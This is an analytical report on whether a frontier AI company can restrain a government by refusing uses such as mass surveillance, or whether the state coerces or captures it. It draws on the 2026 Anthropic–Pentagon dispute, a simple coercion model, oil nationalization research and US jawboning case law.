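# Can an indispensable AI company check a government, or does it become the government's instrument?

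## The hope that an AI company can say no, and the argument against it

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a product endangers government systems, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

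Governments have long bought from private firms what they could not make themselves, and AI has deepened that dependence. A handful of companies train the most capable models, which defense and intelligence agencies want, and some of these companies attach conditions to their use. Some people think these conditions could limit what a government can do to its own citizens. Others expect a government to try to control any company it cannot do without.

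### The check by refusal

A check by refusal is a limit on government power that works because a private firm declines to supply something. As an argument it runs:

1. The government cannot carry out a certain use, say the automatic monitoring of a whole population, without a top AI model.
2. Only a few firms can supply such a model.
3. All of those firms refuse to supply it for that use.
4. Therefore the government goes without.

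Much of the first premise's appeal comes from a worry about who will be left to refuse unlawful orders. A government that wants to spy on its citizens or fire on them has so far needed many people to do it, and some of them may refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces humans in government, nobody will remain to refuse or slow down an unlawful order. The company that developed the model would then be one of the few parties still able to say no. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* accordingly recommends that developers prohibit assisting a coup in their terms of service for government contracts and in the documents that describe how a model should behave.

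The second premise looks sound for now, within limits. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, which shuts out universities. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who writes as a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, counts three or four organizations that can produce a state-of-the-art model. But these organizations overtake one another within weeks, so a firm that no other can match may have two equals two months later.

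The third premise is the most demanding, because one firm's refusal achieves little if another firm sells. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI evidently saw this. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes their appeal to both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon soon after the designation, as Duffy recounts in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

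A company's refusal may also fail in practice, because a contract clause cannot restrain the government if the supplier cannot see a breach. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no record of what the customer did with the model. Gantt (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that federal judges would be very reluctant to stop a president's use of AI in military operations, even after a proven breach. A company can partly avoid both problems by training the model itself to refuse, which doesn't require monitoring. In jhallard's imagined continuation of the dispute, the government then demands a version without the refusals.

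People who defend the check make different claims for it. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) calls the companies' limits essential as long as the law offers no adequate protection, which makes them a stopgap. Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição goes further in Verfassungsblog's *Private Power, Public Values* (2026), arguing that purely public regulation assumes a state that looks after its citizens' rights, and that where the state has stopped doing so, a private firm may be the party that invokes the constitution. Muniz da Conceição adds that an unaccountable firm may equally put its business first.

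### The counter-argument

The opposing argument starts from the same scarcity:

1. The scarcity that gives a refusal its force also makes control of the supplier worth more.
2. A state has means of gaining control that no ordinary customer has.
3. Therefore a government that meets a refusal it cannot shrug off will try to take over the supplier's decisions before it goes without.

The argument depends heavily on its second step. A hospital whose only source of a drug turns it down can do little more than offer more money or look elsewhere. A government can also change the rules under which the supplier exists. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) lists the threats against Anthropic as termination of the contract, designation as a supply chain risk, and possible use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president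 put government orders first and direct some private production. Only a state could make the last two threats. A company can't easily move out of reach, either. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive could use its existing powers to prevent a frontier company from leaving.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the military, but says that if they are heading that way, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. The Cairo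 Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reaches a milder conclusion, that once the armed forces depend on frontier models for cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the supplier.

Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful governments do to telling everyone else to accept it. That complaint is fair but does not refute the prediction. Wiblin also argues that a government that feared private companies with the power of armies would presumably act against the whole industry and ask Congress for new powers, rather than single out one firm over contract terms while signing with its rivals. That seems right, and it makes the 2026 dispute poor evidence for the nuclear version of Thompson's argument. The plainer version requires only that a government wants a product on its own terms and cannot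 easily get an equivalent, which is how Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* explains the Pentagon's pressure.

The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* mocks the government for calling Anthropic both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security. This does look incoherent as a legal position, but it is roughly how the counter-argument predicts the government would behave.

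### The premises in dispute

Both sides accept that the model is valuable and hard to replace. The hopeful side must also assume that the firm would still make its own decision under pressure, which the four steps above don't state. Courts might protect that independence, or coercion might do the government too much political damage. The other side denies that the firm would stay independent. It must assume in turn that the government can gain control without giving up more than it is willing to, and that what it gains control of will keep its value.

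jhallard attacks that last point, and does so while granting the government any legal power it likes. Suppose officials force a lab to hand over its current model. Within a quarter the model is no longer at the frontier. Suppose they then compel the lab to retrain it without its refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, a few senior researchers resign, the reorganization slows every other team, and investors begin to price in the risk of seizure. At the end the government controls a company that has fallen behind, and the frontier has moved to somebody else. This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and jhallard concedes that for some military purposes a model behind the frontier is good enough. Bulk surveillance could well be one of them, in which case the government may not mind much what happens to the lab afterwards.

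A third position is that the government can replace the firm, contrary to what both arguments assume. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that if Anthropic stands firm, the government "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else." The effect of a refusal depends on substitutability, the share of a firm's value to the government that the next-best supplier could provide. The lower it is, the more a refusal hurts the government and the more reason the government has to take over the firm. The hope therefore depends on a middle range, in which a firm is hard enough to replace that its refusal matters and hard enough to subdue that the government tolerates it. Whether such a range exists, and how wide it is, depends on how difficult it is for the government to take control.

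Some people who worry about abuse of government power still do not want AI suppliers to be hard to replace. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends limits in developers' contracts and also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This is sensible protection against a rogue company, but it gives any single company less leverage when it refuses a government's demands.

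### Pivotal firms, capture and control

A pivotal firm is a supplier whose refusal would leave a government clearly worse off, because no other supplier is nearly as good. A firm is pivotal only for particular uses and only while its lead lasts, so the same company can be pivotal for cyber operations but replaceable for drafting memos.

Capture by the state means that a government gains lasting control over a firm's decisions. Political scientists normally use "state capture" for the reverse, in which firms control the state. *Evolution of Business-State Interaction in Russia* (Yakovlev 2005) describes how Russia went from one to the other in about five years. In 1998 and 1999, business magnates known as oligarchs had heavy control over federal and regional authorities. By 2003 and 2004, the state clearly dominated big business. Yakovlev calls the later danger, informal control of firms by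 officials, "business capture", which is close to what this report means by capture by the state. A firm that gives in once has not been captured, because the loss of control must last. Capture also doesn't require a change in the firm's ownership.

A government can win a firm's cooperation through co-optation, which means offering benefits such as contracts, permits, access or protection, or through coercion, which means imposing or threatening a loss. The two blur over time, because once a firm has a contract, the government can threaten not to renew it.

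Nationalization means the state takes ownership of a firm, with or without compensation. Soft nationalization means the government gains increasing control over a firm that stays in private hands. The research group Convergence Analysis described the soft form in *Soft Nationalization*, which predicted that the US government would use one policy after another and treat outright ownership as a last resort. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, however, applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships.

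### The government's instruments

In rough order of severity, a government can use:

- **Informal pressure**, or jawboning: officials lean on a firm without issuing a formal order.
- **Benefits and regulation**: the government grants or withholds contracts, permits and electric power, and tightens or relaxes the rules.
- **Exclusion**: the government stops buying from the firm and may make its contractors stop too.
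- **Orders**: the government compels the firm to supply something, or forbids it to supply someone.
- **Part ownership**: the state takes shares, perhaps a golden share, a small holding with a veto over named decisions.
- **Full ownership**: the state takes the whole firm.

The ranking reflects how much of the firm's freedom the government claims, not how much damage it does. Excluding a firm can hurt it more than taking a minority stake in it. Rozenshtein compares the supply chain designation to a secondary boycott, because it could force defense contractors to drop Anthropic's services entirely. Eight of the ten largest US companies reportedly used Anthropic's products.

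Governments don't have to take the steps on the list one at a time, either. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move gradually from reporting duties to conditions on releasing a model and then to classified joint work, and will seriously consider seizure only if all that fails or a crisis intervenes. But the Pentagon threatened exclusion and an order together, with a single deadline of 5:01 p.m. on February 27. The pairing is odd, because if the military can manage without Claude, as exclusion presupposes, it doesn't need an order.

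Some government measures apply to every supplier at once. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal procurement rules, then still in preparation, that would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Under such rules, a firm could still refuse to sell to the government, but it could no longer sell to it while excluding particular lawful uses.

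### Three outcomes of a refusal

A refusal can end in three ways:

- The government does without the use.
- The government switches to another supplier and gets the use there.
- The government gets its way with the first supplier.

A company's refusal checks the government only if the government then goes without what the company refused to provide. To people inside the company, that outcome feels the same as the government switching to another supplier, because either way the company's product isn't used for the thing it objected to. But for a person under surveillance, the government switching suppliers is the same as the company giving in, since the surveillance happens either way. Rozenshtein's February 2026 list of possible endings to the Anthropic dispute did not include the government doing without. The endings he listed were that Anthropic would loosen its terms, that the government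 would find substitutes, or that the parties would reach an awkward compromise.

Whether the Pentagon gained the two uses by switching to OpenAI depends on the terms of their agreement. Duffy notes that OpenAI said it had secured every safety term Anthropic had sought and more. If those terms hold, the government still has to do without the two uses, but if they are weaker than they sound, it gained them by changing supplier.

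The military was also still using Claude less than 24 hours after President Trump had ordered the government to stop, according to the Internet Governance Project. This does not show whether the government obtained the specific use that Anthropic had refused, which is what matters here. Anthropic had never objected to military use in general. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the company had never objected to particular military operations, and that military decisions belong to the department.

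### When control is legitimate and refusal is not

The government's case that it should prevail, as presented in the Washington Times (2026), is that private companies have supplied the US military with radar, jet engines and GPS without a veto over their use, and that contractors, unlike elected leaders, don't answer to voters. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon's threats are disproportionate but makes the same point, arguing that nobody would want a fighter jet's manufacturer to choose its missions.

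Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's exclusions but objects to the company setting them, and calls it "reverse regulation" when private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. Gantt argues that nobody elected the company's leaders, that a new chief executive could quietly revise the terms, and that a limit sitting unnoticed in a contract removes the pressure on Congress to put one into law.

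Wiblin replies that being able to force people to work on projects they oppose hardly makes a state more democratic. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But the popularity of this particular refusal does not show that companies in general should have the power to refuse. Some have used comparable power in ways that few voters had any say in. Just Security points to Elon Musk's ability to shape the battlefield in Ukraine by switching Starlink satellite coverage on and off.

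"Captured" therefore describes who controls a firm's decisions and is not by itself a criticism. A legislature that passes a law on military AI, with courts to review how officials apply it, may end up controlling much of what AI companies do. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls for legal limits on military uses and stronger legal protections around government procurement. An official who threatens a firm with ruin to get past a contract clause may gain the same degree of control with much less right to it. Companies' refusals also differ in how legitimate they are. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine that a later president's AI supplier is Musk's company xAI, and that it declines to let its models help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law.

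## Why being indispensable makes a company worth controlling

Simple arithmetic can show how hard a firm must be to replace, and how hard to subdue, before its refusal restrains a government. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Economists have built fuller versions of the same calculation, backed by data, to explain why governments seize oil companies.

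### The government's calculation

Suppose that a firm refuses to supply an AI model for a particular use. The government can accept the refusal and buy the next-best product, or it can try to force the firm. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- V is what the firm's full cooperation would be worth to the government.
- s is the share of V that a substitute supplies.
- d is the share of V that survives coercion. It falls below 1 if, for example, key staff leave.
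- p is the chance that coercion succeeds.
- C is what coercion costs the government in money, time, legal trouble and political support.

A government that accepts the refusal gets sV. A government that coerces pays C, then gets dV with probability p and falls back on the substitute with probability 1 − p. Coercion is the better choice when

pdV + (1 − p)sV − C > sV,

which simplifies to

p(d − s)V > C.

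The left side is the expected gain from coercion. V measures what the government wants, whether or not it ought to have it, so the calculation is the same for a ministry that needs a model to defend hospitals against hackers and for one that wants to read everyone's mail.

Now let V = 100, p = 0.7 and C = 20, and vary the other two:

| s | d | Gain from coercion | Cost | What the government does |
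|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −7 | 20 | Switches supplier |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 35 | 20 | Coerces |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 7 | 20 | Accepts the refusal |

With a good substitute (s = 0.9), the government loses only 10 if the firm refuses, and forcing the firm would leave it worse off than using the substitute. With a poor substitute, the government does better by coercing the firm if the firm would keep most of its value under pressure (d = 0.8). If coercion would destroy more than half of that value (d = 0.4), the government does better using the poor substitute, even though it loses 70.

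A refusal therefore constrains a government only where substitutes are poor and coercion is burdensome, unlikely to work, or destructive of what it seizes. With these numbers, coercion is worthwhile only if d exceeds s by more than about 0.29. A government whose best substitute supplies 0.3 of the value will coerce a firm if d is above roughly 0.59 and leave it alone if d is lower.

The calculation also shows how much leverage increases the danger of coercion. If the substitute gets worse by 0.1, the government loses another 10 from the refusal, and its gain from coercion rises by 7. A rise in V has the same effect. In the third case the gain is 7% of V, so the firm can sustain its refusal at V = 100 but not once V passes about 286. The firm stays safe however valuable its product becomes only if d is below s, meaning that a seized firm is worth less than a willing rival.

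Governments can also raise s directly by improving the substitute. jhallard sorts AI labs by how capable they are and how willing they are to cooperate, and notes that a government can build up a willing lab that lags behind as well as coerce a capable one that resists. It could steer chips, electric power and permits towards the willing lab. In the second case above, coercion leaves the government with an expected 45, while a substitute improved to s = 0.9 would give it 90, so the government should build up the rival if doing so costs less than 45. This is slow, because new chip orders take months or years to arrive.

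### Punishing a firm the government could replace

By the reasoning so far, a government should ignore a firm with a near-perfect rival. Governments don't always do so, and one reason is the effect on everybody else who is watching. Let R be the value of deterring other suppliers from refusing. The rule becomes

p(d − s)V + R > C.

If a substitute is worth more to the government than anything it could extract from the firm by force, the government can punish the firm and use the substitute. The first term then drops to zero, and punishment is worthwhile whenever R exceeds C. In the first case, an R of 25 is enough. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, when OpenAI was ready to sell to it, looks like an example.

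R can have a legitimate basis beyond spite, since a defense ministry that buys from many contractors has a fair reason to worry about its planning if each of them may reopen the question of how the military uses its equipment. But R depends on having someone to deter. If a company is the sole supplier, the government gains a lot from coercing it, but R is small. If it is one of several good suppliers, the gain from coercion is small but R is large, so neither position is entirely safe.

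R can also be negative. jhallard expects that if the government coerced one lab, investors would lower their valuations of all of them, because any of the others could be next. The remaining labs might then compete to be the easiest partner for the government to work with, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve. But the government would be choosing the lab most visibly eager to sign rather than the one likely to have the best model in six months, which it mostly can't observe.

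### Whether importance also protects the firm

The weakest assumption in the model is that C stays at 20 whatever the firm is worth. A pivotal firm probably has more customers who would suffer from an attack on it, richer investors, better lawyers and more public sympathy. Doubling C to 40 in the second case is enough to make coercion a net loss.

Suppose that C is always a fifth of V. The condition for coercion is then p(d − s) > 0.2, so a firm's value has no effect on whether it is coerced. Otherwise, as a firm becomes more valuable, coercion becomes more likely if C grows more slowly than V and less likely if C grows faster. The argument against the check by refusal depends on C growing more slowly. That may be right in a war, when V can rise suddenly while the firm has about as many allies as before, but it need not be in ordinary times.

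Financial backing can protect an AI lab from being destroyed while giving the government a way to influence it. In jhallard's imagined dispute, the lab's backers include some of the country's largest companies, so its collapse would damage the wider economy. To prevent that, the government underwrites the lab's loans and computing contracts, and demands board seats in return.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

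The theory starts from what economists call the hold-up problem. One party spends money on something that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, such as a pipeline to a single customer. The other party can then demand better terms, because the investor would lose much of the investment's value by leaving. An investor who foresees this may spend too little or nothing at all.

A long contract and a court offer private firms some protection from each other, but that protection is weak when the other party is a state. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, three economists who study oil nationalizations, note in their summary for VoxEU that a government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. They quote a former chief executive of BP as saying that every contract in oil exploration and production gets renegotiated. A company's remaining protection is that the government wants something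 from it later. Oil majors seem to understand this. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) describes how they push more of their dealings in countries with weak property rights into later years, which gives a government more to lose if it breaks the deal early.

Raymond Vernon applied the same idea to multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), calling it the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes his argument. The first deal favors the company, because the host country needs its money and skill and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has built mines or wells, which it can't move and the government can seize, bargaining power passes to the government. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions, and sometimes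 expropriates the company's assets. In terms of the model, d is low before the company builds and high afterwards, because a well keeps pumping whoever owns it.

### Why private ownership does not settle who decides

Vernon's companies lost out because they could not remove their assets. Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, explain how a firm can end up serving politicians even if nobody takes anything from it. In their model, a politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, because the extra workers will be grateful voters, and can offer the firm public subsidies in return. With an AI company, the politician might instead want to use its model in a way the company would rather not permit.

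Shleifer and Vishny distinguish between who receives a firm's profits and who decides how many people it hires. Suppose private managers control hiring. If they make no deal with the politician, the firm hires no surplus workers and gets no subsidy. But both can do better if the managers hire some extra workers and the politician pays for them with public money. So politicians can influence even a private firm that makes its own hiring decisions. In principle, Shleifer and Vishny write, "there is no magic line that separates firms from politicians" after privatization.

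If the politician controls hiring, for example through regulation, then leaving bribes aside, more private ownership means more surplus workers and smaller subsidies, because the politician can make the private owners, rather than the treasury, pay for the workers. A regulated private firm may therefore serve politicians more than a state-owned one does. This gives a government a good reason to stop short of nationalization, since it may get more of what it wants by controlling the firm's decisions while the owners bear the cost.

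How much the government would pay for a deal also depends on what it would get if talks failed. In the model's second case, coercion would leave the government with an expected 45, so it would pay up to 55 for full cooperation worth 100. In the third case, its only alternative is a substitute worth 30, so it would pay up to 70. Being able to coerce lets the government pay less for cooperation, even if it never carries out a threat. Counting only the firms that governments attack will therefore understate how much coercion matters.

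Shleifer and Vishny add two complications that matter for AI companies. First, a politician who takes a bribe to leave a firm alone can demand another, and no court will enforce the deal. Informal concessions to a government have a similar weakness, because a company that gives way to end a dispute has no assurance that the next official won't reopen it. Second, what they call a "decency" constraint limits how generously a politician can subsidize a firm that is already profitable. Under that limit, profitable firms run by their own managers hire fewer surplus workers, since a firm that needs no help is harder to win over. jhallard described the leading AI labs in early 2026 as far from profitable and committed to buying computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, which suggests that some of them could use the help.

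### What governments did to oil companies

The oil industry has the best data on when governments take over valuable firms, because expropriations are hard to hide and oil prices are public. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) covers nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version covered 73 nationalizations, up to 2002.

They ask why governments expropriate private oil companies, which tend to be more efficient than state-owned ones. A government should do better by leaving them in place and taxing them more when prices rise. Their answer is that, with no outside enforcer, a government keeps its promise not to expropriate only while the future benefits of efficient production outweigh what it could seize today. When the oil price is high enough, seizing the company is worth more, so the government does it even though it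 is wasteful.

Guriev and colleagues tested this by comparing when expropriations happened with how far the oil price was from its long-run trend, and with each country's scores for democracy and constraints on the executive. They also controlled for fixed differences between countries, so the comparison is largely between different years in the same country. Expropriation was more likely when prices were above trend and when institutions were weak. Most cases were in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. They almost vanished in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil was cheap, and returned with high prices in the 2000s.

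*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) estimated the size of these effects with different data and a different method. It covered 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counted the founding of a majority state-owned oil company as a nationalization. The predicted chance of nationalization in a given year was about 1% at an average oil price and about 4% at a price three standard deviations above average. Even then, most governments left the companies alone in most years. The exception was 1974, after the price had jumped by 4.5 standard deviations. Qatar's predicted chance rose from 35% to 62% in a year, and Gabon's rose from 9% to 34%. The predicted chance for the United States peaked at 10% that same year, but it never nationalized its oil industry.

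*Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) comes closest to the calculation above. In its model, a government expropriates whenever the direct benefit exceeds the cost. Stroebel and van Benthem found that when the oil price was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of expropriation was 0.84 percentage points higher. When the country's past oil and gas production, their measure of local expertise, was one standard deviation higher, the chance was 0.79 points higher. The expertise result is more relevant here because expertise is a rough measure of d, and the result fits the idea that governments seize more often when they can run what they seize. The price effect is less solid than it looks, since in some versions of the test it appears only after they control for income and production.

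The evidence that good institutions protect companies is weaker still. Stroebel and van Benthem criticize Guriev and colleagues for including many countries that produced no oil or gas and so had nothing to expropriate. Once they excluded those countries and controlled for income and production, the effect of constraints on the executive was no longer statistically significant. A different index, which rates the risk to investors, did predict expropriation, but one of its components is the risk of expropriation, so the test is partly circular. Mahdavi found that moving from full autocracy to full democracy cut the predicted chance of expropriation from 3% to under 1%, but called the support for this modest at best. The evidence from oil therefore gives little reason to expect that courts and legislatures will raise C for an AI company.

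Some nationalizations had little to do with price. Iran took over its oil industry in 1951, when oil was cheap and its government faced fairly strong constraints for a non-democracy. Mahdavi attributes the takeover to resentment that Britain had long taken a larger share of the profits than Iran did. Saudi Arabia, which split its profits almost equally with the United States, waited until the 1970s to nationalize. A government may also take over a company because it and its citizens believe, sometimes with good reason, that the company has been keeping too much of what belongs to them.

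The costs (C) depend partly on what other governments have done, and can fall quickly once one has nationalized. Mexico and Iran both suffered oil embargoes after nationalizing, but Mahdavi found that governments were more likely to nationalize in the year after other countries had done so, presumably because retaliation then seemed less likely.

Many governments settled for less than outright seizure. In 2006 Royal Dutch Shell sold half of the Sakhalin-2 field, plus one share, to the Russian state company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its license. When Venezuela demanded control of foreign oil projects in 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, but Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up their controlling stakes and stayed. This fits SAIS ISEP's finding that nationalization increases the state's share of the revenue but can shrink the total. SAIS ISEP also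 reports that newer producers such as Kenya and Ghana have preferred less direct forms of participation.

Companies also made concessions in advance. Stroebel and van Benthem studied 2,468 contracts in 38 countries and found that where the executive faced fewer constraints, the government's take rose more steeply with the oil price. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, van Benthem advises companies to write contracts that give the government just enough of a windfall to deter it from expropriating. If both sides knew the government's cost of breaking the deal, such contracts could prevent every expropriation. Seizures happen partly because the company can't see that cost and sometimes guesses wrong. An AI company that refuses a government makes the same kind of guess about C.

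### Where Vernon's bargain fails, and where AI fits

Vernon's prediction was much less accurate outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained how the companies fared, but it did not automatically shift towards governments. It could shift where the technology was mature and the business was not tightly integrated with operations abroad. Where technology kept changing, the company's bargaining position weakened very slowly and could even improve, presumably because the government still needed whatever came next. By the early 2000s many scholars of international business thought that the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful model. Findings conflict even for oil. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*,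 a study of Venezuela, cites work by Kennedy and Tiede (2011) as contrary to the results of Guriev and colleagues.

On Kobrin's evidence, AI developers should be in a strong position, since few technologies have changed faster. Unlike oil in the ground, a seized model goes out of date, so d is low for any use that needs the best model available.

However, AI labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, buildings, gas turbines and grid connections that a government can hold hostage, as Vernon described. jhallard estimates that a government could reassign an existing data center to a friendlier lab within weeks, if that lab were able to run it. This would raise s more than d, because the substitute lab would benefit.

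The other trend is that labs are using AI to do more of their own research, and jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. Governments have long managed executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability, and the automated lab would lose less of its value under pressure. In the model, if d rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the refusal that held in the third case fails. A government might do best to wait, because the lab would weaken its own position as it automated more of its research.

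The oil data also mostly concern foreign companies. A government that seizes one risks embargoes and sanctions from abroad, but it usually has public support at home. An American AI company facing the US government has no foreign state to retaliate on its behalf, but it has American customers, employees and shareholders, and it can sue in American courts. These differences could make C higher or lower, and the oil studies don't show which.

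The two kinds of company also differ in what they can concede. Oil companies and governments mostly quarrel about money, which they can split in any proportion, and both can use the public price of oil to estimate how much there is to split. An oil company can give up a slightly larger share and keep the field. An AI company that refuses on principle to support mass surveillance has no equivalent small concession to make. It can offer a lower price or help with something else, but the government may want only what the company has refused.

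## Informal pressure and the law of jawboning

Jawboning is easy for a government because a request needs no statute or public explanation, and engineers won't resign over a request they never hear about. In the calculation above, suppose asking has a cost of 2 instead of 20 and works only three times in ten, but leaves the firm with 0.8 of its value. If the best substitute is worth 0.3, the expected gain is 15. A government therefore has reason to try asking before anything harsher, and to ask firms it would never bother to coerce openly.

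### How a request becomes a threat

An official asks a firm to do something and mentions no penalty, but has the power to investigate the firm, license it or buy from it. The firm considers what the official could do to it and how likely that is, and complies if refusing seems worse than going along. Afterwards the firm has no order to appeal and often no document to show a judge, and it can describe the decision as its own.

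The Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025) recounts how a New York borough president wrote to a billboard company about a controversial sign that a local church had paid for. The letter made no explicit threat, but he used official letterhead, invoked his authority, told the company to contact his legal counsel, and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" it drew from its billboards in the borough. In 2003 the same court held that this could amount to an implicit threat. An official writing to a leading AI company could mention far more, including its contracts, permits and access to electric power.

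Informal pressure doesn't depend on what the official intends. An official who only wants to make a suggestion may frighten a nervous firm, and a firm that already wanted to drop an unpopular customer may be glad to blame the government. Courts have to tell these cases apart from the outside, usually years later.

### From *Bantam Books* to *Murthy*

American law on jawboning grew out of the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Most cases therefore concern officials who pressure one private party in order to silence another.

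*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the founding case, and the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) retells its facts. A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered "objectionable" for young people. It also told the distributor that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general and that the local police had the lists. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor withdrew the books, and their publishers sued. The commission had no power to punish anyone and argued that it was only giving advice. The Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and its compliance was not voluntary.

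In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or gave it "significant encouragement", to the point where the choice is legally the government's own. The Court did not say how much encouragement that takes. Nursing homes in New York had decided to move patients to cheaper, less intensive care, and the patients claimed a constitutional right to notice and a hearing. They could succeed only if the homes' decisions counted as the state's. The Court ruled that they did not, although the state licensed and subsidized the homes and paid the medical bills of more than 90% of their patients. Under this standard, an AI company could depend on the government for its revenue and permits and still count as making its own decisions.

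In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), Thomas Dart, a sheriff near Chicago, wanted to shut down the adult section of a classified advertising website. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, and both stopped handling payments for the site, much as payment networks had cut off WikiLeaks in 2010. A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, compared his method to killing a person by cutting off the oxygen supply rather than by shooting, and ruled for the website.

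In *NRA v. Vullo* the Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that don't carry other people's speech. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that supervises banks and insurers. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. The policy covered even intentional criminal acts with a gun, and New York law does not allow such coverage. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. About two weeks later Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, she raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April Vullo sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and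 two other companies later paid fines totaling $13.3 million and gave up NRA-endorsed insurance programs, including lawful ones.

The case reached the Supreme Court before trial, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true. On that basis, they ruled unanimously for the NRA. They held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", with the aim of punishing or suppressing speech. The insurance broke the law, but that did not change the result, because Vullo could pursue the violations but not use them to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

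To separate persuasion from coercion, the lower courts had developed a test with four factors, which the Supreme Court accepted as a useful guide:

- the official's word choice and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. Justice Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the factors are only guideposts, and that the appeals court erred partly because it considered the allegations one at a time.

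The Court heard *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) on the same day as *Vullo* and reached a very different result four weeks after deciding that case. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The opinion quotes a White House official who was unhappy with Facebook and wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." In public, White House staff raised possible changes to antitrust law and to the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had drawn on the standard from *Blum* to rule that officials coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms' decisions. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, without deciding whether that ruling was right. It held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which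 requires a personal injury that is traceable to the defendants and that a court order would be likely to remedy.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency also reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) similarly reports that at least three labs had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the Trump administration asked them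 to pause. The agency pushed back on these reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026).

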